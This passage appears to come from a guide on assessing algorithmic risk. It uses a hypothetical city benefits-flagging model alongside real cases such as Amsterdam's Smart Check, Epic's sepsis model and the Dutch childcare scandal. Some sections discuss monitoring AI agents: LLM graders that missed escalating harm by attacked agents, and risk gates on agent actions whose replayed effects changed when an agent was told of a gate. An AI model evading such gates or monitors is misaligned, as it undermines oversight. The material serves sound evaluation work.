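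Several models can also make the same mistake. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had three models from different companies grade records of AI agents under attack, from 0 for no harm to 6 for a chain of increasingly serious actions, such as sending someone's data to an outsider and then deleting it. The models agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91. But all three gave a 4 to every record in which a program applying the scale's definitions found such a chain, because they scored the worst single action and missed the escalation. These chains were rare, so counting the program as a fourth rater left alpha almost unchanged, at 0.92. An assessor who saw only alpha would not know that the models had misgraded all of the most serious cases.

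People can also be consistently wrong. In the CVSS survey, 112 of 196 participants thought the question about availability covers access to data, but the official guide limits it to the performance and operation of the service.

If the city wants a model to score complaints, it should compare the model's scores with people's on cases that were not used to write the model's instructions, and report the results for the most severe cases separately. Tempest-Walters adds three tests for bias: whether the model gives higher scores to text that sounds more confident, to longer versions of the same content, or to text from its own family of models. The city should repeat all these tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

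### Separate mistakes, missing facts and values

Two assessors may give the same late payment a 2 and a 4 because one of them misread the date or did not know that the family had no savings. They may also agree on every fact but disagree about how much weight to give a child's month of anxiety.

Averaging assessors' scores reduces the error from careless mistakes, as long as the mistakes are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. With four assessors, the random error in the average is half that of a single score.

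Averaging the scores is a poor remedy for missing facts. If the caseworker has seen the bank statements and the supplier hasn't, the average is probably worse than the caseworker's score alone. The city should show both of them the statements and ask them to score the risk again.

When assessors disagree about values, averaging their scores can hide a choice that someone ought to make openly. The psychiatrists who differed consistently over the models' limits explained why in interviews. One was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The other gave a high score only if the model reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Jafari and colleagues consider both positions defensible. A score halfway between them matches neither standard, and a developer who trained a model on it could not say what the model was supposed to do.

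Adding more raters doesn't help with this. If r is the ICC of one rater, the ICC of the average of k raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r at 0.186, reaching a reliability of 0.75 would require averaging the scores of 14 psychiatrists. That average would be stable, but it would still be a compromise between their different standards.

The Delphi method helps to tell these kinds of disagreement apart. Experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries, who assessed 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. An expert who had misread a definition could notice this from the others' reasons and correct the answer. Disagreement that remains after three rounds is therefore more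 likely to be real, although some experts may move towards the majority.

Saeri and colleagues judge that experts still disagreed about who is vulnerable to each risk mainly because the facts are uncertain, and that better evidence could settle this. They attribute the remaining disagreement about who is responsible mainly to differences in values. For example, more data won't settle whether a company that supplies computing power should be responsible for harm that arises when other companies' AI systems interact.

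On severity, the experts differed most about the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Several of the risks have no past cases from which to estimate that chance. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons, would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. The average would be the same whether every expert said 21.5% or half said 1% and half said 42%. A government might reasonably respond differently in those two cases, so it needs the spread as well as the average.

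Repeated rounds of scoring can't fix a badly framed question. One of the 24 risks concerned harm to AI systems themselves, but the severity scale covered only harms such as death, financial loss and damage to democracy. The experts interpreted the question in different ways, and Saeri and colleagues left the answers out of their main charts. They warn readers not to take the low scores to mean that the experts thought the risk was unimportant.

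### A scoring procedure for the benefits office

Suppose the city wants to score how badly late payments hurt people, using 60 closed cases. It starts by describing an anchor case, a typical example, for each level:

| Severity | Anchor case |
|---|---|
| 1 | The payment is a week late, and the family's savings cover the gap |
| 2 | The family has to borrow money for food or rent |
| 3 | The family falls behind with the rent or has its electricity cut off |
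| 4 | The family loses its home, or someone becomes seriously ill |

The middle levels probably need the most examples, because people usually find it easier to recognise an extreme case than to place one in the middle. In the Delphi study, the experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of that gap is automatic, because a median at the top of the scale means that at least half the experts chose that level.

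The city then trains two assessors, perhaps a caseworker and someone from an advice centre, on about ten other cases. They discuss where their scores differ, and the city rewrites any instructions they understood differently. The 60 test cases should include plenty of severe ones. If 55 were mild, the test would barely measure how well the assessors recognise an eviction caused by a late payment.

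Each assessor scores all 60 cases alone, working from the same file, and writes a sentence or two explaining each score before seeing the other assessor's. Without these explanations, nobody can tell later whether a disagreement came from a mistake, a missing fact or a difference in values.

If the assessors agree on 42 cases, differ by one level on 15 and by two levels on three, and each uses all four levels equally often, weighted kappa with quadratic weights is 0.82. The city should decide before the test what value it will accept. Tempest-Walters proposes a minimum of 0.61, with linear weights, before anyone relies on a model's scores. In the highest-risk group, the lower end of the 95% interval would have to meet a stricter minimum. The same rule would suit human assessors, but 15 severe cases would give a very wide interval. The city would have to test more severe cases or admit that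 it can't yet tell whether the assessors agree closely enough on them.

A third person then adjudicates the 18 disagreements. Ten might be mistakes, such as a misread date, which the adjudicator corrects. In another five, one assessor may have overlooked a document or the file may have been incomplete, so the adjudicator obtains the facts and asks both assessors to score the case again. In the last three, the assessors might disagree about whether a family lost its home if it gave the home up and moved in with relatives before the landlord went to court. The adjudicator shouldn't settle this alone, because the answer affects how the city will treat every similar family. The council can decide, and its decision becomes a new anchor case.

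The city should keep the assessors' original scores and calculate agreement from those, because the scores will always match once the assessors have settled their differences. It should publish the full table of original scores, the number of disagreements of each kind and the range of scores for any case that remains in dispute. "Severity 3 or 4, depending on whether moving in with relatives counts as losing a home" is more useful to the council than an average of 3.5. If one assessor's score would stop the launch and the other's would allow it, the official who approves the model needs to know before signing.

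Assessors' standards can change over time, just as applications do. Every six months, the city can mix ten old cases in with the new ones, without telling the assessors which are old, and check whether the old cases still get the same scores.

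## Compare the original assessment with later evidence

Before launch, the supplier's test led the city to expect 38 wrong flags a month. The audit later put the number at about 95. Comparing the two figures tests the first assessment's predictive validity, meaning how well it predicted what happened once the model was in use.

### Fix the forecast before the results arrive

The comparison is fair only if nobody can change the forecast afterwards. The city should therefore send its auditor a dated copy of the approval record on the day an official approves the launch. The underlying rule is to keep what people knew beforehand separate from what they learned later, which Paz (2025) calls "temporal observation discipline" in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*.

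The forecast also has to be specific enough that later evidence could prove it wrong. No outcome could disprove "Some applicants may experience delays." The city could check a forecast such as "The model will flag between 25 and 58 correct applications a month during its first six months", provided it has also said who decides whether an application was correct.

A model's measured performance can depend on how the outcome is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a model that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits, and the share of visits with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%. The model's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without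 it, ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A different definition gave the best result on another measure, which depends on false alarms. Someone who chose the definition and measure after seeing the results could make the model look excellent or mediocre.

A forecast should also do better than a simple guess. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares predictions of how often language models would misbehave with the rates after release. Simulating ordinary use predicted the rate better than deliberately challenging prompts did in six of nine categories of disallowed content. But simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rate in only three of the nine categories where the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, compared with eight of the 11 where it changed more. The benefits office could similarly check whether the supplier's test predicted wrong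 flags better than last year's share of fruitless investigations did.

One year of data gives limited evidence about how often a rare harm occurs. The original forecast for evictions ranged from 0.05 to 4.6 a year. The probability of no evictions in the first year would be 95% at the lowest rate and 1% at the highest. A year without evictions would therefore be good evidence against the highest rate, but it could hardly distinguish one eviction every 22 years from one every two.

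### Judge the forecast without knowing the outcome

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. *Postdiction* describes this hindsight bias as hard to correct. For example, after President Nixon's visit to China, people overestimated how well they had predicted its results.

*Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* separates three forms of hindsight bias, which can occur independently. In the benefits office, the casework manager might wrongly remember having worried about long delays. An auditor might feel that the model was bound to make mistakes with a new payslip. A councillor might insist that anyone could have predicted the problem. The dated copy corrects the manager's memory but doesn't address the auditor's or the councillor's reaction.

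*Complexity in simulation-based education* reports that safety experts have long complained that hindsight bias distorts accident investigations and the blame that follows. It also mentions an experiment in which nurses read the same description of a patient, some with a physician's final statement and some without. The city can use a similar design by giving the launch file to two groups of outside reviewers, telling only one group about the eviction, and asking both how likely serious harm looked at launch. The difference between their answers estimates the bias, and the uninformed group's answer is the better guide to what the department could have foreseen.

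### When a warning prevents the harm

A correct warning can look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose the assessors predicted four evictions a year, and the city responded by making its payment system release money automatically after 21 days. If nobody then lost their home, the council might decide that the assessors had exaggerated the risk and scrap the safeguard.

To avoid this, the assessors should write two forecasts, one with the safeguard and one without. The city can check the first directly, but to check the second it has to look at the steps that would have led to the harm. If the system released 20 payments a month on day 21 while the investigations were still weeks from finishing, the danger of long delays was real. If no payment reached day 21, the safeguard never took effect and the forecast of long delays was wrong.

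Hospitals have the same difficulty. If a doctor treats a patient promptly after an alert and prevents the sepsis, the alert counts as a false alarm. Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that alerts may prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues avoided both problems with a silent test, in which the model scored patients every 15 minutes but no clinician saw the scores. The city could run its model silently for two months before any flag delays a payment, though this would not show how caseworkers respond to flags.

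### Why the test and the audit should not be pooled

The supplier's test found 20 wrong flags in 1,000 correct applications, and the audit found 20 in 400. Adding them together gives 40 in 1,400, or 2.9%, which looks like a better estimate because it uses more data. But if both samples had the same underlying rate, the difference between them, measured in standard errors, would be

(0.05 − 0.02) / √(0.0286 × 0.9714 × (1/1,000 + 1/400)) ≈ 3.0.

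Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 400 comparisons. The two samples almost certainly measured different things, and the pooled rate, equal to 54 wrong flags a month, describes neither. The pooled rate also depends on how many files each side checked. If the supplier had tested 10,000 applications and wrongly flagged 200, pooling would give 2.1% and almost completely hide the higher error rate the audit found.

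To assess the present harm, the city should use only the audit's rate of 5%. The test is still evidence of what it was reasonable to expect at launch.

Other figures have to change too. Wrong flags rise from 456 a year to 1,140. If the model still catches 60 errors a month, which the audit's sample was too small to confirm, 61% of its flags are wrong, up from 39%. In the investigation, about eight in 100 wrongly flagged families appeared to fall into rent arrears because of delays, within the original range of one to ten. If that rate holds for all wrongly flagged families, about 91 a year fall into arrears. With the original guess that between one in 100 and one in ten of those lose their homes, the forecast becomes roughly one to nine evictions a year. The audit included too few people with irregular earnings to estimate the rate for them, so that needs a separate sample.

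None of this explains why the rate was higher. Each possible explanation needs a separate check:

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed the model or the flagging score | Run today's system on the supplier's original 1,000 cases | Far more than 20 wrong flags |
| The test was unrepresentative | Audit a random sample from the first month of use | The rate was already about 5% |
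| The applications drifted | Run the unchanged model on samples from successive months | The rate began near 2% and rose |
| The reviewers used different standards | Have the auditors re-mark flagged test cases without seeing the supplier's answers | They judge more of them to be correct |

The monthly flag counts are an easy first clue to the cause. At the audit's rate, the model would raise about 155 flags a month, well above the alarm limit of 127. If the counts were that high from the first month, the test was probably unrepresentative or someone set the score wrongly at launch. If they stayed near 98 until the payslips changed in February, drift is more likely.

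Several explanations may each be partly right. If the share of applicants with irregular earnings doubled to 20%, the overall rate would rise to only 2.9%, so this change alone can't explain the audited rate of 5%. Suppose 20 of the 400 audited files contain the new payslips and 12 of those were wrongly flagged. The other 380 files would then have eight wrong flags, or 2.1%, almost exactly the forecast, and the original test would have been sound for the applications it covered. The city can fairly exclude the files with new payslips because the investigation identified the payslips from other evidence. If the city instead searched the audit for groups to remove until the rate looked acceptable, it could make almost any forecast look accurate.

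### Which risks people foresee

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 460,000 model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models, on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks. Of those sections, 96% were exact copies of others, and many were the unfilled template. Rao and colleagues extracted 2,863 distinct risks, then compared how often each kind appeared in the model cards, in a repository of risks named by researchers and in the AI Incident Database.

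| Kind of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44%) and technical failures (37%). Together, these problems made up about half of the incidents. Developers largely overlooked what people might deliberately do with their models. Likewise, a supplier to the benefits office would readily mention uneven error rates but might not think of another department using the flags as a list of fraud suspects.

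However, the comparison is weak evidence of how well each group foresaw harms, because it shows how the groups divided their attention and doesn't match any model's predicted risks with that model's later harms. Copied sections are counted every time they appear, which inflates the share for bias if the most copied text is about bias. Some incidents also happened before the developers wrote their cards. Researchers' greater attention to social and economic harm may prove justified, since the database tends to miss gradual harms. A proper test would compare dated risk lists for particular models with the harms from those models over the next several years.

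### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's Smart Check is a real system that closely resembles the benefits model. It scored welfare applications so that staff could investigate those most likely to contain errors. The city assessed the system's effects on human rights and consulted outside experts. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, still records what the city expected before the 2023 pilot.

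| Expected | Found in the pilot |
|---|---|
| Fewer needless investigations | More investigations |
| Better selection than by staff | Almost no improvement |
| More equal treatment of different groups | Women and Dutch nationals more likely to be wrongly flagged |

An earlier test had shown the opposite bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality. The city changed how much weight different past cases had in training, and the gap nearly disappeared on the same test data. The city then tried the model on live applications.

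Lighthouse separates two failures. The model flagged too many people, probably because its threshold for flagging was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, while staff had flagged only about 7% of real applicants. Raising the threshold could have fixed that. The reversed bias was harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports nearly 1,600 applications. Assuming half came from women, the gap would be 1.8 standard errors if the model wrongly flagged 15% of men, and 2.8 if it wrongly flagged 30%.

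The city had decided in advance to measure fairness by the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. In the model's first version, this was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch applicants. But among flagged applicants, the model was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch. If the city hadn't chosen a measure beforehand, either group could have appeared to be the one treated unfairly, as with COMPAS.

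Sources still disagree on basic facts about the pilot. It ran from April to July according to the register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The Pulitzer Center describes staff reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse says the model fully replaced their screening. If Lighthouse is right about the screening, the comparison with staff uses staff results from a different period.

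The city could have foreseen from the training data that the model would flag too many applications, but the earlier tests gave no clear sign that its bias would reverse. In 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates had objected that the experiment threatened fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A successful pilot would not have resolved that objection. The city stopped the project in November 2023 and went back to having caseworkers screen applications. Its own analysis found that caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

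### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a US maker of hospital software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. A well-known outside validation in 2021 found that it performed poorly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83 across several such studies. Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they think a patient has an infection, so the model could get credit for predicting what the doctor already suspected.

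Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. This time Epic's own estimate, an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, was close to the outside result of 0.82 to 0.92. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites.

It was still an incomplete guide to what hospitals would experience. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, and the score used as that threshold varied from 14 to 37. The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model gives them no reliable score. These patients made up 30% of all cases at the University of Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the share caught there to about 42%.

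The evidence is less certain on how much the model adds to doctors' own judgement. Its AUROC fell only slightly when Wong and colleagues measured it against the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. In Dutta and colleagues' silent test, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered a lactate test. The first version stayed in use despite its poor results, and more than 100 organisations still had it in August 2025.

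### When a change requires a new assessment

Any change that breaks an assumption behind the forecast calls for a new assessment, but how much the city must redo depends on what changed:

| Change | What still holds | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Model: the supplier retrains it | The list of people affected and the harms they could suffer | All error rates, on old and new cases |
| Data: the form or the mix of applicants changes | Results for applications the change doesn't touch | A random sample of the affected applications |
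| Users: new or fewer caseworkers handle the flags | The model's error rates | Waiting times and tests of the safeguards |
| Purpose: another department wants the flags | Very little | The whole assessment, including whether to allow the use |

Moving a model to a new place also counts as a change. A hospital that copied another hospital's alert setting for the Epic model could miss far more cases or raise far more alarms than it expected.

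Ten updates that each look harmless could together double the number of wrong flags, and the supplier could miss this if it compares each version only with the one before. The city should compare each version with the last one it assessed in full, and decide in advance how large a difference will trigger a new assessment.

### Estimate the effect of a change from past logs

The city can assess some changes partly from records it already has. If it raises the flagging score, the logged scores show which flags would disappear. If it lowers the score, the log shows which applications the model would newly flag, but nobody investigated most of them, so the city has to check a sample to estimate how many of the new flags would be correct.

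Agents are harder to reassess because one changed action can alter everything that follows. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, studied systems in which a second model scores each action for risk and a gate blocks actions above a set score. Their method replays every logged run under the proposed rule up to the first decision that would change. If no decision would change, the logged outcome stands. If the proposed rule would end the run, the organisation counts the harm done before that point and states what it assumes about the rest. If the rule would block an action and let the agent try something else, the organisation can't tell from the log what would have happened next.

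Suppose the city has logs of 1,000 cases handled by its document-requesting agent, and it proposes a stricter gate on payment holds. In 900 cases nothing would change, and 20 of those involved a wrongful hold. In the other 100, the gate would refuse an action before any harm occurred. The logs alone therefore put the risk between 2% and 12%. The city can narrow this by restoring the system to its state just before each refusal and running it on from there:

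risk = harm settled by the log + unresolved share × harm rate in the reruns.

If ten of the 100 reruns end in a wrongful hold, the estimate is 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.10, or 3%.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with 7,200 logged runs of an agent typing commands in an isolated computer environment, counting any breach of a stated policy as harm. They finalized their predictions before looking at the live results.

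| Share of runs with harm | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range from the log alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Estimate with reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live result | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The approval rule required strong evidence that harm was no more than 25%, and a minimum rate of success at the task. The log alone was not enough to decide either case. With the reruns, the first gate failed the rule and the second passed, as they did on the live results. Treating every refusal as the end of the run would have put harm under the first gate at 24.5% and led to its approval. With the log already available, the reruns needed about half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to decide both cases.

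The log also has to record when harm happened. Suppose a gate would have stopped a run at its third step. If the log records only that the run caused harm, reviewers can't tell whether the gate would have prevented it, because the harm may have come at the second step. In one set of 300 runs, recording harm at each step let researchers certify that a gate would keep harm below 6.4%. Without that detail, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9%.

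Replay assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't react to news of the change. When the researchers announced a gate in the agent's instructions, it abandoned more tasks than replay had predicted. Starting conditions also affect the measured rate of harm. An agent that took over another's work caused harm in 11.5% of live runs, but a test that started it in a clean workspace put the rate at 17.8%. The experiments used models from a single family and agents that weren't trying to evade oversight, so the close match with live results may not hold for other agents.

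People outside the computer are a further obstacle for the benefits office. The city can restore a file to its state on 3 March, but it can't find out how an applicant would have answered a letter the agent never sent. Replay also fails almost completely when the agent's underlying model is replaced. In Zhao and colleagues' test, a new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so the old log couldn't be used to assess the new model's risk.

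## Decide who must answer, and for what

The model wrongly flagged about 95 correct applications a month, when the city had expected 38. The council can't tell from this error whether anyone behaved badly, because a forecast's accuracy doesn't establish how carefully it was made. To judge the department's conduct, the council needs all three records.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
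|---|---|---|
| Assessment before launch | Which harms officials foresaw and accepted | Whether they later acted on what they wrote |
| Logs and alarm records | Who knew of a problem, and from what date | Whether the problem hurt anyone |
| Investigation and audit | What happened, to whom and why | Whether anyone could have known at the time |

If the assessment doesn't mention a harm, the council needs other evidence that officials should have foreseen it. Either an advice centre's case files from before the launch or published reports about similar systems would be enough.

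### Three versions of the eviction

In each version, the model flags the family's application on 3 March because it misreads the new payslip, and the family loses its home in June.

**Nobody considered the risk.** The launch assessment predicts 38 wrong flags a month but doesn't discuss what a late payment does to a household. The department argues that nobody could have known an employer would redesign its payslips. This is a poor defence, because courts in common-law countries usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. Any advice centre could have told the city that families without savings miss the rent when their money is late. If outside reviewers who don't know about the eviction also list missed rent as a likely harm, the people who wrote and approved the assessment have much more to answer for than the caseworkers, who never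 received a rule about long delays.

**The department ignored the alarm.** Here the assessment named the risk and set an alarm at 127 flags a month, and March ended with 155. The log shows that the head of benefits opened the alarm on 1 April and closed it without ordering the 30 investigations or paying the undisputed amounts. This is strong evidence of what the head knew, but closing the alarm explains little of this family's loss if the rent was due that day. Under the 21-day rule, the money should have gone out on 24 March, and the failure of that rule probably contributed more to the family losing its home.

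The ignored alarm matters more to other families. At the audited rate, the model was wrongly flagging 57 more households a month than the city had forecast. If the head did nothing until the family's letter arrived in September, the model wrongly flagged about 285 extra households from April to August, and a prompt response would have spared many of them.

**The department took reasonable care.** The city had tested an automatic release, and the payment went out on 24 March. The head of benefits investigated the alarm within a week, and the supplier corrected the fault in April. But the family had been repaying old rent arrears in weekly instalments, and the landlord evicted them after they missed three. The assessment had described this residual risk, and an official had accepted it.

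Nobody was negligent, but the department still owes the council an explanation, and the council may decide that 21 days is too long. The family may also deserve compensation, since the city benefited from the model and the family was harmed by its mistake. The family would probably get nothing under negligence law. Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm must pay for it, however careful they were. The city could also set up a compensation fund for such cases without waiting for a court ruling.

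### What each of them can ask for

The family may not know a model was involved. Under the GDPR, it can ask the city for a copy of its personal data, and the city normally has a month to reply. It should ask when the model flagged the application, which version flagged it, who saw the flag and why the payment stayed on hold. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them, but the city is unlikely to owe one before the high-risk rules apply. Neither right lets the family see other applicants' files, so it can't find out whether the model made the same mistake with neighbours.

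A data protection authority can order the city to hand over any information needed for an investigation. Under the AI Act, the market surveillance authority can demand the supplier's technical documentation and training data and, as a last resort, its source code. That authority should also ask what other customers had told the supplier. If three other cities had complained about payslips in January, the supplier knew of the fault before the family applied.

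A court can order each side to disclose documents that bear on the claim, and can question witnesses under oath. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which applies to software put on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence if a claim is plausible, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so the family could use it if the delay made someone ill, but not for the loss of a rented home.

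Regulators can also demand records under laws that aren't specific to AI. In 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported that it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later in October. These demands don't establish that either company broke the law, but an incident log that engineers kept for their own use can become evidence of whether a company told its customers the truth.

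### Divide responsibility along the supply chain

Suppose a large AI developer built the component that reads payslips and rents it to the supplier. The developer, the supplier, the city and the city's staff then all contributed to the eviction. When many people help to produce an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible, which is known as the "many hands" problem.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that AI services make the problem worse, because the people involved now work in separate organisations that may not know of one another. An organisation usually knows its direct partners, and perhaps their partners, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon. In the example, the developer doesn't know that a misread payslip can stop a benefit payment, and the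 city doesn't know how the developer tested its component, or even that the component exists. Often nobody knows enough about both production and use to assess the risk, so Cobbe and colleagues doubt that risk management is a suitable way to govern such systems.

That argument goes too far for the benefits office. The city has only one supplier, and it can use the contract to require that supplier to name its subcontractors, announce updates and test the model on local payslips. The argument is much stronger for general-purpose services that thousands of customers use on standard terms. Their providers often reserve the right to change or withdraw the services at will, and disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use them.

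The law can also put the burden on the wrong organisation. In data protection law, the customer is usually the controller and the AI provider is a processor, which acts on the customer's instructions. But a small firm can't realistically instruct Amazon or Microsoft. Cobbe and colleagues note that the EU's top court looks at who really has control, whatever the contract says, but only once someone brings a case. They also objected to a rule in the draft AI Act that makes a customer responsible for a provider's duties if the customer puts a system to a new, high-risk use. The customer might then have to vouch for training it never saw. The final Act keeps the rule but generally requires the original provider to share information and give technical access.

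*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes to allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. For the payslip fault, this might give:

| Party | Contribution | Knowledge | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its component misread overtime pay | General error rates, but not this use | Publish the component's limits and warn of updates |
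| Supplier | It turned the misreading into a flag | How the model would use payslip data | Test unfamiliar payslips, or send unclear ones to a person |
| City | It stopped the whole payment over one flag | Flag counts, and how long payments were on hold | Automate the release after 21 days |
| Casework manager | Nobody released payments during the manager's leave | The 21-day rule | Ask for a deputy |

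On these facts, the supplier should answer mainly for the wrong flag and the city for the eviction, because only the city controlled the money. The developer has little to answer for unless it hid a known fault or changed the component without telling anyone.

The manager is the easiest person to blame, but is one of the least responsible. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for failures they barely controlled. The official who approved a safeguard that depended on one person being at work has more to explain. The opposite excuse is to blame the computer, which Helen Nissenbaum listed in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies those barriers to machine learning. A caseworker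 who had the corrected payslip on the desk and still left the payment on hold can't blame the model for that.

The family shouldn't have to work out these shares before anyone pays it. Many legal systems have joint and several liability, which lets an injured person recover the full sum from any one of the responsible parties and leaves those parties to divide it among themselves. A review of the supply-chain paper, published in the online law journal Jotwell, notes that the many-hands problem has already prompted arguments for strict liability and for enterprise liability, which falls on the business as a whole. Either would help the family more than a precise theory of blame. But the city will recover the supplier's share only if the contract allows it. An investigator will probably also need contracts and invoices to trace the chain, since *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still describes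 the evidence of dependencies between organisations as underdeveloped.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Its risk model used nationality to help choose whose childcare benefit to check. But much of the damage came from a rule outside the model. Parents who couldn't account for a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

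Several investigations together established the harm. In 2017 the National Ombudsman found that 232 families had been treated disproportionately harshly in one fraud investigation. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws then pursued the story for years. Parents who asked for their files in 2019 received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out. In 2020 the data protection authority found that the administration had used nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. At the end of that year, a parliamentary committee that had questioned ministers and officials under oath published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law.

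The most important evidence of what the administration knew was a memo from March 2017, in which Sandra Palmen, one of its legal advisers, wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. The administration could dispute her reasoning, but it could no longer claim that it hadn't been told. Her superiors didn't follow the advice, and parliament didn't see the memo until late 2020.

The consequences were mostly political. The junior minister responsible resigned in December 2019 and the whole government in January 2021. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million over the nationality data and later €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Both fines moved money from one part of the state to another. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation. The courts had also failed parents, as the Council of State, the highest administrative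 court, upheld the demands for full repayment until October 2019.

Compensation has also gone badly. The state promised each recognised victim at least €30,000 after a quick check. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, based on seven sources and internal documents, that the finance ministry had paid at least 20,000 parents who were not victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). At €30,000 each, that is at least €600 million. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and the mistake delayed help for real victims. The ministry isn't asking for the money back. One family received almost €700,000 before a court concluded that it had not been a victim (Welingelichte Kringen, *Gezin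 dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton*, 2026).

The government's progress report for the first half of 2026, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026), says that nearly all the full individual assessments are finished and that claims for further damages are moving faster. But Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that Sandra Palmen, who wrote the memo and is the state secretary in charge, had to step in again in September to prevent delays.

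It would have been unfair to make parents prove their losses when the state had blacked out the proof. But paying with little proof sent money to people who weren't owed it and delayed payment to those who were. An office that has kept a full record of each flag and each stopped payment can work out whom it harmed, so it doesn't have to choose between demanding proof from those people and paying with little proof.

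### Paperwork, blame and candour

Critics say that written risk assessments turn into box-ticking. There is plenty of evidence for this, including thousands of copied risk sections in developers' model cards and the Canadian department that answered a question about rights with a paragraph about its backlog. A more cynical objection is that officials commission assessments so that they can blame the process if something goes wrong.

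Whether the document works as a shield depends on who reads it. In the third version of the eviction, the assessment rightly protects the department, because officials did what they had written. In the second version, the same document is the best evidence against them. The council should therefore give no credit for having an assessment, and should ask for proof that each promised safeguard worked. It could also pick a few assessments at random each year and check the answers against the files. Where nobody checks the documents properly, as with New York's hiring audits, the critics are right that they work as a shield.

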